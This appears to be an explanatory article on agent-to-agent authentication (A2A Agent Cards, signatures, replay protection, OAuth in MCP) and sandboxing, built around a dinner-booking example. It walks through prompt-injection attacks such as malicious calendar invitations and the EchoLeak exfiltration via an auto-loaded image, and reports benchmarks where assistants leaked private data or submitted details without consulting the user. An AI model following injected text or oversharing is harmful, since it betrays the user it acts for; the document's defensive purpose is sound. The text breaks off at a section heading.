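# Authenticating messages between AI agents and sandboxing AI actions on consumer devices

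## What an AI assistant can do on a device, and how it can be misled

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. An assistant is the agent that acts for the owner of a phone or computer. It opens apps, sends messages and spends money, and it may also have to deal with remote agents, which other people and companies run. Engineers have built two kinds of safeguards for assistants. Protocols let each agent prove its identity and what its user has authorised. Sandboxes limit what an assistant can reach on a device, whatever actions the model chooses.

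Assistants of this sort are now consumer products. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a June 2026 demonstration in which Apple's upgraded Siri looked up the World Cup schedule, planned a party for one match, found a mention of coconut cookies in the owner's old messages and drafted an invitation to a group chat, all without the owner touching an app. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* reports that the upgraded Siri has since arrived with iOS 27 as a beta with a waiting list and can draw on messages, emails and photos.

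Older software acts on button presses and completed forms, which leave little doubt about what the user agreed to. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online login), South (2025) points out that an agent has to work from less explicit input, such as a typed sentence, a scanned invoice, or a forwarded email thread. The agent must guess from this input both what the user wants and how much authority she meant to give it.

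### From request to action

Suppose Ines asks her phone to book dinner for four on Friday, pay the deposit and put the dinner in her calendar. The restaurant has its own agent, which takes bookings and asks for a deposit of 40 euros. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that an agent runs. For this errand, the loop goes roughly as follows.

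1. The assistant keeps a running block of text, its context. At the start this holds only the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool (calendar, payments, messages to remote agents).
2. The assistant adds Ines's request to the context.
3. It sends the whole context to the language model. The model returns either a final answer or a call to a tool, such as "read the calendar for Friday evening".
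4. Ordinary program code runs the tool.
5. The tool's result goes into the context as well. Here that means Friday's appointments, with their titles and notes.
6. The model receives the longer context and chooses again. The assistant writes to the restaurant's agent, reads the reply, pays, adds the calendar entry, and stops when the model returns a final answer for Ines.

The model only produces text. The code around it turns some of that text into actions, such as changing a calendar or charging a bank card, so that code is the natural place for any limit that must hold even when the model's output calls for a bad action.

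By the time the assistant pays, its context contains one sentence from Ines and a lot of text from other people: the restaurant's messages and the notes on every appointment that somebody else sent her. The model receives all of this text "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Tokens are the short chunks of text that a model processes. Models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they cannot reliably identify whose instructions they are following.

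### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that a model follows as if its user had written it. A job applicant might hide an instruction in his CV for the recruiter's software to approve him for interview. Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where someone directly coaxes a model into output that embarrasses its maker. The victim of prompt injection is usually the user, who may never see the injected text.

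Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison can mislead. Developers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the typed text to the database in a form it can never run as a command. The same fix doesn't work for a language model, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, instructions and data alike. Developers can train a model to prioritise its user's words or mark outside text as data, and both make attacks less likely to work, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will prevent them completely. Willison is also critical of products that claim to catch 95%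 of attacks, since an attacker can keep rewording until something gets through.

Whether an instruction in a document counts as an attack depends on what the user asked the agent to do. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only material to summarise if she asked for a summary. A filter that inspects only the document cannot distinguish the two cases. The paper sorts attacks along nine dimensions, including whether the text is visible to the user, whether it takes effect at once or waits for a condition, and whether the system trusts its source. Most of the nine existing benchmarks it maps onto this scheme cover only a small part of it, and 13%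 of the pairwise combinations of categories appear in none of them. A low attack success rate on a single benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of security than it appears.

*Is Apple Intelligence on your iPhone really secure?* (Knutsson, 2026) reports that researchers at RSAC, a cybersecurity organisation, manipulated Apple's built-in AI in 76% of their tests. Apple reportedly strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4, so the figure may be out of date.

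### Three people who could spoil the dinner

An impostor could set up an agent under the restaurant's name, answer the assistant's request and collect the 40 euros. Everything in the conversation might look right, but the user would have no reservation on Friday.

The real restaurant's agent could also ask for more personal information than a booking needs, such as Ines's date of birth, her home address, or the names of her guests. *AirGapAgent (2024)* tested an adversary who invents a reason for such questions. One invented scenario set the restaurant booking during an alien attack, but less extreme "special circumstances" also made the assistant misbehave.

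Later work tested more ordinary pretexts. In *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), assistants with access to a user's emails, finances and medical history worked with a service provider's agent to plan travel, insurance or a house purchase. The agent slipped improper requests into an otherwise sensible conversation. Across seven models from 2025, attempts to extract private details succeeded in 37% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Attempts to cause harmful actions, such as cancelling appointments or buying unwanted extras, succeeded in 2% to 60%.

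A restaurant may be able to get details it does not need through its booking form alone, without conversing with the assistant. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on booking tasks that included reserving a table. When the form had only the usual fields, the agents sent an unneeded detail in 2.4% of episodes. Adding two fields labelled "recommended" raised that to 58%. The result comes from a single-author preprint, and Liu switched the models' extended reasoning off or kept it low, so a strong commercial assistant might do a good deal better. The task itself is not hard, since a simple rule-based program got every case right.

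More capable models leaked more in ConVerse, but larger models were more faithful to the user in Liu's tests. This may be because each field in a form has a correct answer, while being forthcoming is useful in a conversation. Neither benchmark tests that explanation.

The remaining adversary is a stranger with no part in the dinner. He sends Ines a calendar invitation for Friday that contains instructions for her assistant. Ines does not have to open it, because the assistant will read it when it checks whether she is free. *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated attacks of this kind on assistants already in public use, and Google acknowledged the research.

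Criminals already send malicious calendar invitations in bulk, so far mostly aimed at people rather than AI assistants. The security company Check Point counted more than 118,000 such emails in September 2026 and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October, according to Help Net Security's *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (2026). The invitation can appear on the calendar even when a mail filter has quarantined the email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda also found phishing emails with instructions written to manipulate the reader's AI assistant as well as the reader.

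### What the safeguards check

Authentication means checking who sent a message and that nobody altered it. Before paying, Ines's assistant should check that the agent asking for 40 euros belongs to the restaurant. It should also check the message's integrity, and that check should fail if someone changed 40 to 400 or substituted another account number along the way. Digital signatures can be used for both checks, including on messages sent over A2A (Agent2Agent), an open protocol that agents use to find each other and exchange tasks.

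Authorisation means deciding what an authenticated party is allowed to do. In South's wording, a service has to decide whether "this agent" may perform "this action on behalf of this entity at this time". The answer depends on whether the software is the agent it claims to be and whether Ines delegated this task to it. At present, services often cannot separate these two questions, because they cannot distinguish many agents' actions from the user's own. If the assistant logs in as Ines, her bank cannot tell a payment she wanted from one that a stranger's invitation triggered.

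A sandbox limits the files, apps, networks and inputs that an agent can reach, and is enforced outside the model. For the dinner, the phone's operating system could let the assistant use the calendar and the channel to the restaurant, but not the photo library.

Both kinds of safeguard draw on the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the access its current task requires. For this errand, the assistant would need only to see Friday evening in the calendar, make one payment of up to 40 euros to one restaurant, and add one calendar entry. The principle suits programs that do the same thing every day, but an assistant's errands vary, and South notes that granting a flexible agent its permissions in advance is hard to reconcile with least privilege. The alternative is to ask the user every time, which South expects would lead to thousands of requests that people approve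 by reflex.

### The confused deputy

The stranger's invitation exploits a weakness known as the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) with permission to write files in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records.

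The code that wrote the output had been correct until someone gave the compiler its licence. Hardy explained that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the company and some from the user, and no way to state which it was using for a given file. His colleagues first added a command for switching between the two authorities, then found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. To choose where the output goes, a user then has to give the compiler a capability for that file, and an ordinary user would not have one for the billing file.

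Ines's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has her authority over her calendar, card and messages, and anything in its context can influence how it uses that authority. If the stranger's text leads it to forward her messages, the phone allows this because the assistant has the required permissions. Something like a capability, such as a payment permission that works only for this restaurant and this sum, helps but doesn't solve the problem. Hardy's compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each, but a language model has no reliable record of whose words led to which decision. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends focusing on fixed rules, outside the model, that limit what the system can do.

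One such rule, which he takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing a party's text should drop to that party's privileges. Applied strictly to the dinner, this simple rule would leave the errand half done, because after reading the restaurant's confirmation the assistant could no longer write to Ines's calendar, which the restaurant has no right to change. A designer would have to split the job so that one part reads the restaurant's messages and a separate part has access to the calendar.

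### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for when a confusable deputy can give away its owner's secrets. An assistant is at risk if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send information out. In the dinner errand, Ines's calendar is the private data, the invitation and the restaurant's replies are the untrusted content, and the channel to the restaurant's agent is the way to send information out.

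An AI assistant can leak data through something as minor as loading an image. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security found in 2025, a single email planted instructions that Copilot followed when the recipient later asked about something unrelated. The data left through an image that the software loaded automatically, so nobody had to click a link. Scientific American reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known use of it.

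Willison advises users who combine tools themselves to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send information out. But an assistant needs all three to book a table, because it has to see the calendar, read the restaurant's reply, and write back. Avoiding the combination also addresses only data theft. A stranger who gets the assistant to delete Friday's appointments does harm without needing it to send anything out.

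### Which safeguard stops whom

Authentication is the right tool against the impostor, who cannot produce a signature that matches the restaurant's key. This assumes that the assistant has the right key for the right restaurant, and an impostor with a valid key under a similar name might still get through. A sandbox is of little use here because it has to permit the actions involved, paying a deposit and adding a calendar entry.

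A signature does little against the stranger's invitation, because it would correctly show that the stranger sent it. If he has taken over the account of one of Ines's colleagues, the message will even come from a sender she trusts, and Chang and colleagues stress that trust in a source does not authorise every instruction it contains. Choi and colleagues found that a model can also mistake text inside a message for the field that names the sender, so it may get the sender wrong even when the mail system has identified the sender correctly. Encryption does not help either, because it protects data in storage and in transit, and the assistant already has legitimate access to the data. A sandbox does limit the damage. If the assistant cannot open the photo library or contact unknown addresses, an instruction to send photos to an unknown address fails even if the model tries to follow it. The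 stranger can still do harm within the sandbox's limits, for example by having the assistant send Ines's other appointments to the restaurant.

Most of these defences do not stop a restaurant that asks for too much information. The restaurant is who it claims to be, and the sandbox must leave its channel open. Authorisation can limit the payment to 40 euros, but stopping the assistant from sending a date of birth in a message requires some check on what it sends. Liu tried two partial remedies on two of the models, a checklist in the prompt and a filter that removed optional form fields, reviews and advertising before the agent saw them. Neither raised the rate of fully correct episodes by more than 9 percentage points. The most common breach across all 17 models was submitting a detail without consulting the user when she had asked to be consulted about it. This happened in 22% of episodes,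 and neither remedy eliminated it.

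## How one agent proves its identity to another

To catch an impostor, Ines's assistant must first learn which key belongs to the real restaurant, which it may never have dealt with before. A2A gives the two agents a common way to make contact. Google launched the protocol in 2025 and then donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Version 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* counts the companies that back the standard, not the restaurants that run an agent.

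The Agentic AI Foundation now houses the A2A project. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide written for the foundation, is based on the specification as it stood on 17 August 2026 and treats version 1.0 as current. The JavaScript library reached 1.0 only on 22 July, four months after the specification. The libraries also support the older version 0.3, so an assistant may encounter agents using either version for a while.

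For the dinner, a careful assistant would take these steps.

1. Fetch the restaurant's Agent Card.
2. Put the card's text into a standard form.
3. Check the digital signature on it.
4. Find a reason to believe that the signing key is the restaurant's.
5. Open an encrypted connection to the address in the card.
6. Present its own credentials.

### Fetching the Agent Card

An Agent Card is a file that lists an agent's name, address, skills and login requirements in JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields. The restaurant publishes its card at a fixed path on its web domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, so an assistant that has the domain can find the card. The assistant could also consult a catalogue of agents, but A2A has no official one, and Ghumare notes that developers have to choose or build their own.

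The assistant might get the domain from a map listing, a search result, or an old email. This source is very important because if the assistant starts from the impostor's domain, every later check can succeed and Ines will still pay the wrong person.

The assistant fetches the card before it has any reason to trust the other agent. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent-building framework, lists what an attacker could do by altering the card in transit or substituting another: send the assistant's messages to a different server, remove a login requirement, or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. Ghumare describes a variant called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. Cards can also carry prompt injections in their descriptions, a problem covered in a later section.

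### Checking the signature

The restaurant signs the card by running its text through a calculation that uses a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Two programs can write the same JSON card with the fields in a different order or with different spacing, which would make the check fail. Both sides therefore first convert the card to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses an existing standard that sorts the fields by name, removes unneeded spaces and sets a format for numbers.

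The specification also requires keeping an empty description, because that field is mandatory, and removing an empty list of extensions. The `signatures` field is removed too, because a signature can't cover itself.

Suppose the restaurant is called Lume. A real card has more compulsory fields, but two are enough to show the method:

```
{
  "name": "Lume",
  "description": "Deposit 40 EUR"
}
```

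The canonical form puts "description" first and closes the gaps:

```
{"description":"Deposit 40 EUR","name":"Lume"}
```

A2A uses JSON Web Signature, an older web standard, in which a short header accompanies the signed text. The header names the algorithm and the key:

```
{"alg":"ES256","typ":"JOSE","kid":"key-1"}
```

The restaurant's software encodes header and card separately in base64url, which writes any data using only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, and joins the two with a full stop. (Anyone can reverse this encoding, so it hides nothing.) The result is the signing input, a single line:

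```
eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiIsInR5cCI6IkpPU0UiLCJraWQiOiJrZXktMSJ9.eyJkZXNjcmlwdGlvbiI6IkRlcG9zaXQgNDAgRVVSIiwibmFtZSI6Ikx1bWUifQ
```

ES256 signs this line with elliptic-curve arithmetic. The private key is a secret number *d*. The public key is the point *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed point on a standard curve, and nobody knows a practical way to work out *d* from *Q*. The signer computes *z*, a hash (short fingerprint) of the signing input, and picks a fresh random number *k*. It then takes *r* from the horizontal coordinate of *kG* and computes *s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k* modulo *n*, a large prime fixed by the standard. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). The assistant checks it by computing the point (*z*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*, with the divisions also done modulo *n*. If the card is unaltered, this point equals *kG*, so its horizontal coordinate gives *r* again.

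Suppose someone changes the deposit to 400 euros on the way. The assistant rebuilds the signing input from the card it received, not from a copy that came with the signature. In the second half of the line, "NDAg" becomes "NDAw", and everything after it changes too. That gives a different *z*, so the sum no longer gives *r*, and the assistant rejects the card. Without *d*, the attacker cannot compute a valid signature for the changed card.

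The specification's verification steps have the assistant remove fields with default values, but they don't repeat the exception for compulsory fields. If a programmer worked from those steps alone, the resulting code would delete an empty description and reject a genuine card.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key published this card and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the key's holder is honest or good at taking bookings. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave SpiderLabs in which a malicious agent could win most of the available tasks by misusing the skills listed in its card, without breaking any identity check. The signature also doesn't give the restaurant's agent permission to do anything, such as charge Ines's bank card.

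The signature also doesn't prove whose key made it. Its header may include an address for downloading the public key, so an impostor can write a card in Lume's name, sign it with his own key and give that key's address. An assistant that downloads the key from there will find the signature valid. Ghumare therefore separates checking the card from deciding whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

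Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a page about automated checks on agent cards, includes a test for signing keys copied from the worked examples in internet standards. Those examples include the private keys, so anyone can sign with them, and a signature made with one deserves no trust.

A2A 1.0 lets restaurants sign their cards but doesn't require it, although Google and the Linux Foundation both present signed cards as one of its main features. The specification recommends that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card. In AG2, a developer has to switch on signing and checking separately, and Lumar's checks accept unsigned cards. An attacker who has altered a signed card can delete the signature, and an assistant that checks signatures only when it finds them will accept the card. A cautious assistant would refuse all unsigned cards, or at least those from a domain whose earlier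 cards were signed.

There is some experimental evidence that optional signatures are a weakness in practice. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) attacked working versions of two other protocols, CORAL and ACP (Agent Communication Protocol), and assessed A2A from the published literature. They used a list of 14 vulnerabilities covering authentication, authorisation, integrity, confidentiality and availability. Their attacker could intercept traffic, replay tokens and fake metadata, but had no physical access and did not control the language model.

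ACP lets developers choose whether to enforce signatures on the parts of a message. Louck and colleagues could tamper with messages and extract data when the configuration was not strict. CORAL validated messages well and kept sessions apart, but its public implementation did not properly authenticate and authorise callers at the gateway where they connect. The researchers recommend combining CORAL's architecture with mandatory signatures on every message.

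It is less clear how much of this applies to A2A 1.0. According to Waxell, a company that writes about agent identity, ACP merged into A2A in August 2025, and the assessment of A2A predates version 1.0. The specific bugs may not carry over, but the finding about optional signatures probably does, because signatures are also optional on A2A's cards.

### Connecting and logging in

Next the assistant connects to the address in the card over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption that web browsers use. A2A requires encryption in production and recommends TLS 1.3 or later. During the opening exchange, the restaurant's server presents a certificate in which a certificate authority (a company or non-profit that browsers and phones trust for this purpose) confirms that a key belongs to a particular domain. The server then proves that it holds that key.

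So far only the restaurant has identified itself. To let the assistant do the same, the card lists the logins the restaurant accepts, such as a Google account in the specification's sample card. The assistant obtains a credential outside A2A and attaches it to every request, and the restaurant's server must check it every time.

The credential is often a bearer token, a string that works for anyone who has it. It doesn't show who is using it or what Ines allowed. Delegation tokens, covered in the next section, address both problems.

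Authentication also has to protect the booking after it is made. A2A gives each task an ID. Ghumare warns that knowing the ID should not be enough to read the task, and that the server should give the same response whether a task doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to see it. Otherwise a stranger could try IDs to find out which ones belong to real bookings.

### Messages that pass through intermediaries

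Many restaurants would have a booking platform run their agent. The platform's gateway might decrypt each message, inspect it, and forward it over a second encrypted connection. Because TLS protects each connection separately, the gateway can read everything and could change 40 euros to 400 without either end noticing. Backman, Richer and Sporny give this limit of TLS as a main reason for their standard, *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421). Messages can also be read or changed at the sender's end, where an employer may run a device that decrypts and inspects its staff's traffic.

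A signature on the message itself can pass through the gateway, but it would fail if it covered the exact bytes, because gateways legitimately change messages. They reorder header fields, combine fields with the same name, add fields about the route, and convert between versions of HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic. Under RFC 9421, the sender lists the parts of the message that matter. Sender and receiver each build a standard text from those parts of their own copy, and the signature covers only that text, so changes elsewhere in the message don't invalidate it.

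For the dinner, the list should include the request's type, destination and content. Because the standard does not sign the content directly, the assistant has to add a field with a hash of the content and sign that field. The restaurant must then check the signature and recompute the hash. If it skips the hash check, it will accept an altered deposit because the signature is still valid. A server behind a gateway also has to know the address the assistant originally used, because the gateway may have rewritten it.

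Web Bot Auth, a scheme by which automated visitors identify themselves to websites, uses these signatures. In an example on the reference site sysdesign-wiki, the signature covers the name of the destination site and the address where the visitor's operator publishes its keys. A restaurant's website could use such a signature to recognise requests from the company that runs Ines's assistant and treat them differently from those of an unknown program. But the signature in the example doesn't cover the content of the request, so it wouldn't protect the number of guests or the deposit. Developers who want that protection have to add the hash themselves.

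A2A 1.0 has detailed rules for signing cards, but its messages rely on TLS and the login credential. A restaurant and an assistant that want signed messages need to agree separately on how to sign them. The specification warns that when a credential is passed inside messages along a chain of agents, every agent in the chain can read it. It recommends making such a credential usable only by the agent that asked for it, and encrypting it if the content is sensitive.

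### A replayed booking

A signature doesn't show that a message is new. Suppose that at 18:00:00 on Wednesday the assistant signs a request to book Friday's table and take the 40-euro deposit. A dishonest employee at the booking platform copies the request from a log and resends it at 18:00:40 and again on Thursday morning. The message is unchanged, so the signature is valid all three times, and Ines could pay 120 euros for three tables.

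To prevent this, the assistant adds the creation time (18:00:00), an expiry time (18:01:00), and a nonce (a random value it uses only once) to the text it signs. The restaurant's agent keeps a list of the nonces it has seen.

- The original arrives at 18:00:01. The signature is valid, the time is right and the nonce is new, so the restaurant's agent accepts the booking and stores the nonce.
- The first copy arrives at 18:00:40. It is still within the minute, but its nonce is on the list, so the restaurant's agent rejects it.
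- The copy on Thursday has expired.

The employee can't insert a later time or a new nonce, because either change would break the signature. In practice, the message needs both the times and the nonce. Without the nonce, a copy would work for up to a minute. The expiry time lets the restaurant delete each nonce from its list once the message has expired (with a little allowance for clocks that disagree), instead of keeping the list forever. The Web Bot Auth example on sysdesign-wiki expires an hour after its creation, so a site using it would need to store nonces for an hour.

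Replay protection can still fail if it is built carelessly. If the restaurant runs several servers and each keeps its own list, a second server will accept a copy of a message that the first has already received. If the signature leaves out the destination, someone could send the same message to another restaurant. Web Bot Auth also adds a label for the scheme, so that nobody can reuse its signature in a different system.

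If the restaurant's confirmation gets lost, the assistant may sign the request again with a new nonce, and the second request will pass every check above. A2A messages also have their own identifier, which the assistant could reuse when it retries so that the restaurant can recognise a booking it has already made.

### Reasons to trust a key

All of this assumes that the assistant has a good reason to believe a key belongs to the restaurant, and a name alone is a poor one. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) examines four protocols: A2A; MCP (Model Context Protocol), which agents use to call tools and read data sources; Agora, which agents use to negotiate their own message formats; and ANP (Agent Network Protocol). It identifies twelve risks and rates the likelihood and impact of each when someone sets up, runs or updates an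 agent or server.

Those ratings are expert judgement, but the paper also includes an experiment on MCP, which doesn't require software to verify which provider a tool comes from. The researchers connected several servers at once, tried various rules for choosing between them, and measured how often a call ran the wrong provider's tool. If two servers both offer Ines's assistant a tool called "book_table", the assistant can't tell from the name alone which one is the restaurant's.

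**Web domains.** The most familiar method, and the one A2A is built around, ties the key to a web domain. If the assistant downloads the signing key from the restaurant's own domain over TLS, the certificate shows that the key came from whoever controls that domain. Most certificate authorities check only that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to place a certain file on the site. An impostor who registers a similar domain can therefore get a valid certificate for it. Domains still suit the dinner best, since most restaurants already have one and Ines may recognise it.

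**Workload identities.** Domain names are too coarse to identify individual programs inside a company. The booking platform may run hundreds of programs on one domain, and it has to identify which one is requesting the payment records. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely used open standard, gives each running program, or workload, a name within the company's trust domain. Before issuing a certificate, a helper on the machine checks details of the program requesting it, such as which user account it runs under or which software image started it. The certificates are short-lived, often lasting about an hour, and the helper renews them automatically, so nobody has to store a permanent password in the program.

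Only parties that accept the company's root keys can rely on a SPIFFE name. Two companies can exchange those keys, but Ines's phone can't do that with every restaurant in town. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, is developing ways to carry such identities across systems, including with RFC 9421 signatures. In the dinner example, this kind of identity is best used behind the restaurant's public address, where the platform can use it to distinguish the booking agent from its other programs.

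**Decentralised identifiers.** A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its owner creates without going through a central registry. Looking it up returns a document with the owner's public keys. Anybody can create a DID, so proving that one belongs to a particular restaurant also takes a verifiable credential, a signed statement in which somebody else vouches that, for example, "this identifier belongs to Lume". ANP uses DIDs, and so does AgentDID, a system by Xu and colleagues.

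In AgentDID, the agent's owner creates two key pairs. One can change the agent's record on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls), and the agent uses the other for daily work. An agent that loses its working key therefore doesn't lose control of its identity. Issuers then test the agent and sign credentials about the model it runs, its tools, and its compliance with rules.

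When Ines's assistant meets such an agent, it sends a fresh nonce. The agent signs its credentials together with the nonce and sends them back. The assistant looks up the agent's public key and checks the signature and the nonce. It then checks that it trusts each issuer and that the credentials are about this agent and haven't expired. Because the assistant chose the nonce, it doesn't need a synchronised clock or a long list of old values, but it has to wait for an extra exchange of messages.

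Xu and colleagues ran AgentDID on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. They report delays of seconds and transaction fees below one US dollar. That seems tolerable for a restaurant if it pays mainly to create or change its record, though it would be a lot to add to every small message. They also tested many agents authenticating at once, a test they found missing from earlier work on decentralised identity.

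The system still requires decisions about whom to trust. The assistant needs a list of acceptable issuers, and an issuer has to find out who controls the agent. Xu and colleagues suggest that the issuer consult a trusted registry or look for the identifier on a website whose owner has proved control of the domain. In the second case, the decentralised identity depends on an ordinary web domain. A later section discusses how much an agent reveals about its owner each time it shows a credential.

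Unlike the other schemes, AgentDID checks an agent's current condition as well as its identity. The assistant can give the other agent a small test, such as summarising a text, fetching today's date and computing a hash with a named tool, all within a time limit. It can also ask for a signed hash of the conversation so far and compare it with its own, to check whether the other agent has lost track of the conversation.

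Both checks are useful against faults, but they are weaker against a dishonest agent than the paper's security proof suggests. A correct hash does not show that the named tool computed it, and a dishonest agent could pass the test on to a more capable one. For the conversation check, the proof assumes that a false hash requires a forged signature. But an agent under an attacker's control has its own key, so it can keep a clean transcript and sign its hash while acting on different text.

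### Copied agents

An agent is software, and its key usually is too, so both can be copied. Suppose someone steals a complete copy of the restaurant's agent, including its memory, login tokens and private key, and runs it on another computer. The earlier check uses the public key *Q*, the hash *z* and the signature (*r*, *s*). The copy can produce a valid signature for any *z*, just as the original can, so no calculation on these values can distinguish the two agents. A nonce doesn't help, because the copy can sign a new one. AgentDID's proof rules out impostors who don't have the agent's working key, so it doesn't rule out this copy.

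A stolen key does more damage the longer it stays valid. Bernstein, a server program, signs the Agent Cards it publishes with a permanent key from its key store. A thief who copies that store can sign as the server until someone notices and revokes the key. A certificate that expires after an hour limits the damage if the thief can't renew it. SPIFFE's check on the machine may prevent renewal, since the stolen program would be running on a different one.

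Numbering messages can also reveal a copy. If the restaurant's agent numbers its messages and somebody receives two different messages with the same number, two agents are probably using the same key. The repeated number doesn't show which agent is the original.

Copies are often legitimate, though. On a busy Friday the booking platform may start ten copies of the restaurant's agent and shut nine of them down at midnight. Ines has no reason to care which copy takes her booking, but the platform may need to find out which one charged her twice, or to shut out one that an attacker has taken over. It can give each copy its own key under a shared name, and withdraw one key without stopping the other copies.

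The strongest protection against theft is to keep the key in hardware. Modern phones have a protected chip, or a protected part of the main processor, that creates a private key and never releases it. The assistant sends this hardware data to sign and gets back a signature, so a thief who copies all the phone's files doesn't get the key. This protection is less certain on rented cloud computers, because the "chip" may be software that the provider can copy along with the rest of the machine.

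Hardware stops the key from leaving the chip, but it doesn't control what the key is used to sign. Malicious software that has taken over the assistant on Ines's phone can request signatures from the chip just as the assistant does. The phone could require a fingerprint each time, but that would interrupt her for every message.

Remote attestation, a hardware-signed report of which software a machine is running, can show the restaurant that the assistant's program is genuine. The stranger's calendar invitation changes the text that the model reads but not the program, so the phone would still report genuine software and the chip would still sign whatever the misled assistant sent.

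## How an agent proves what its user has authorised

A signature can show the restaurant which assistant is writing to it, but not what Ines allowed that assistant to do. The weakest arrangement doesn't show this at all. Ines types her password into the assistant, or lets it use a browser where she is already logged in, and the assistant then acts as Ines.

Suppose Lume takes bookings through a platform where Ines has an account. If the assistant logs in with her password, the platform, like her bank in the earlier example, can't tell the assistant's actions from hers. It also can't tell whether she set a limit on the deposit. The assistant can do anything she can do there, such as cancel her other bookings or replace her saved bank card. To stop it, she has to change her password, which may lock out other programs she still wants to use.

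South calls this impersonation and argues for replacing it with delegated authority, in which an agent proves which permissions its user gave it and can still be told apart from the user. Delegated authority only works if the service supports it. An agent that operates a website through its buttons and forms bypasses the permission checks that the service built for other programs.

### Permission through OAuth

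OAuth is the web standard behind the screens where users decide whether an app may read their calendar. It gives the app limited access to an account without revealing the password. MCP, the protocol agents use to call tools, also uses OAuth. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, so MCP's rules affect many agents.

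The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Suppose Lume's platform runs an MCP server with tools for checking which tables are free and making bookings. The assistant would get permission roughly like this.

1. It calls the booking server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply includes the scope that the request needs, such as `tables:read`, and the address of a file about its login arrangements. A scope is a label for one kind of access, and each service defines its own.
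2. The file tells the assistant which authorisation server to use. This is the program that asks Ines for consent and issues tokens. The platform can run it or leave that to another company.
3. The assistant identifies itself, for example with a web address where its maker publishes its details.
4. It picks a random secret and computes the secret's hash. Then it opens the authorisation server's page in Ines's browser and sends along the hash, the scope, and the address of the booking server.
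5. Ines logs in on that page, reads what the assistant wants, and agrees. The assistant never receives her password.
6. The browser returns to the assistant with a one-time code. The assistant sends the code and the secret to the authorisation server, which hashes the secret, compares the result with the hash from step 4, and issues an access token.
7. The assistant attaches the token to every request. The booking server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, and names this server as its audience (the service it is for).

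The secret in steps 4 and 6 protects the code, because someone who intercepts the code on its way through the browser doesn't have the secret and can't work it out from the hash. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore tells assistants to stop if the authorisation server doesn't support this check.

The audience check keeps a token for one service from working at another. Without it, a dishonest booking platform could try Ines's token at her calendar provider. A server also may not pass her token on to another service. If Lume's platform has to call a payment company, it needs a separate token issued for that company. Such chains are common, and Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical MCP deployment can involve several clients, servers and organisations.

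The July revision also discourages an older form of step 3, in which any program could register itself automatically. South had criticised this for producing large numbers of anonymous clients.

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Authorisation servers should issue short-lived tokens, but the specification sets no maximum lifetime.

Permissions also tend to grow during an errand. The assistant starts with `tables:read`, but when it tries to book, the server refuses and requires another scope, such as `bookings:write`. The assistant goes back to Ines for a new token. The specification recommends that it request the old scopes together with the new one, so it keeps the access it still needs. Late in a long errand, its token may therefore cover everything it has done so far, even though the next step needs only a small part of that access.

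### Binding a token to a key and an agent

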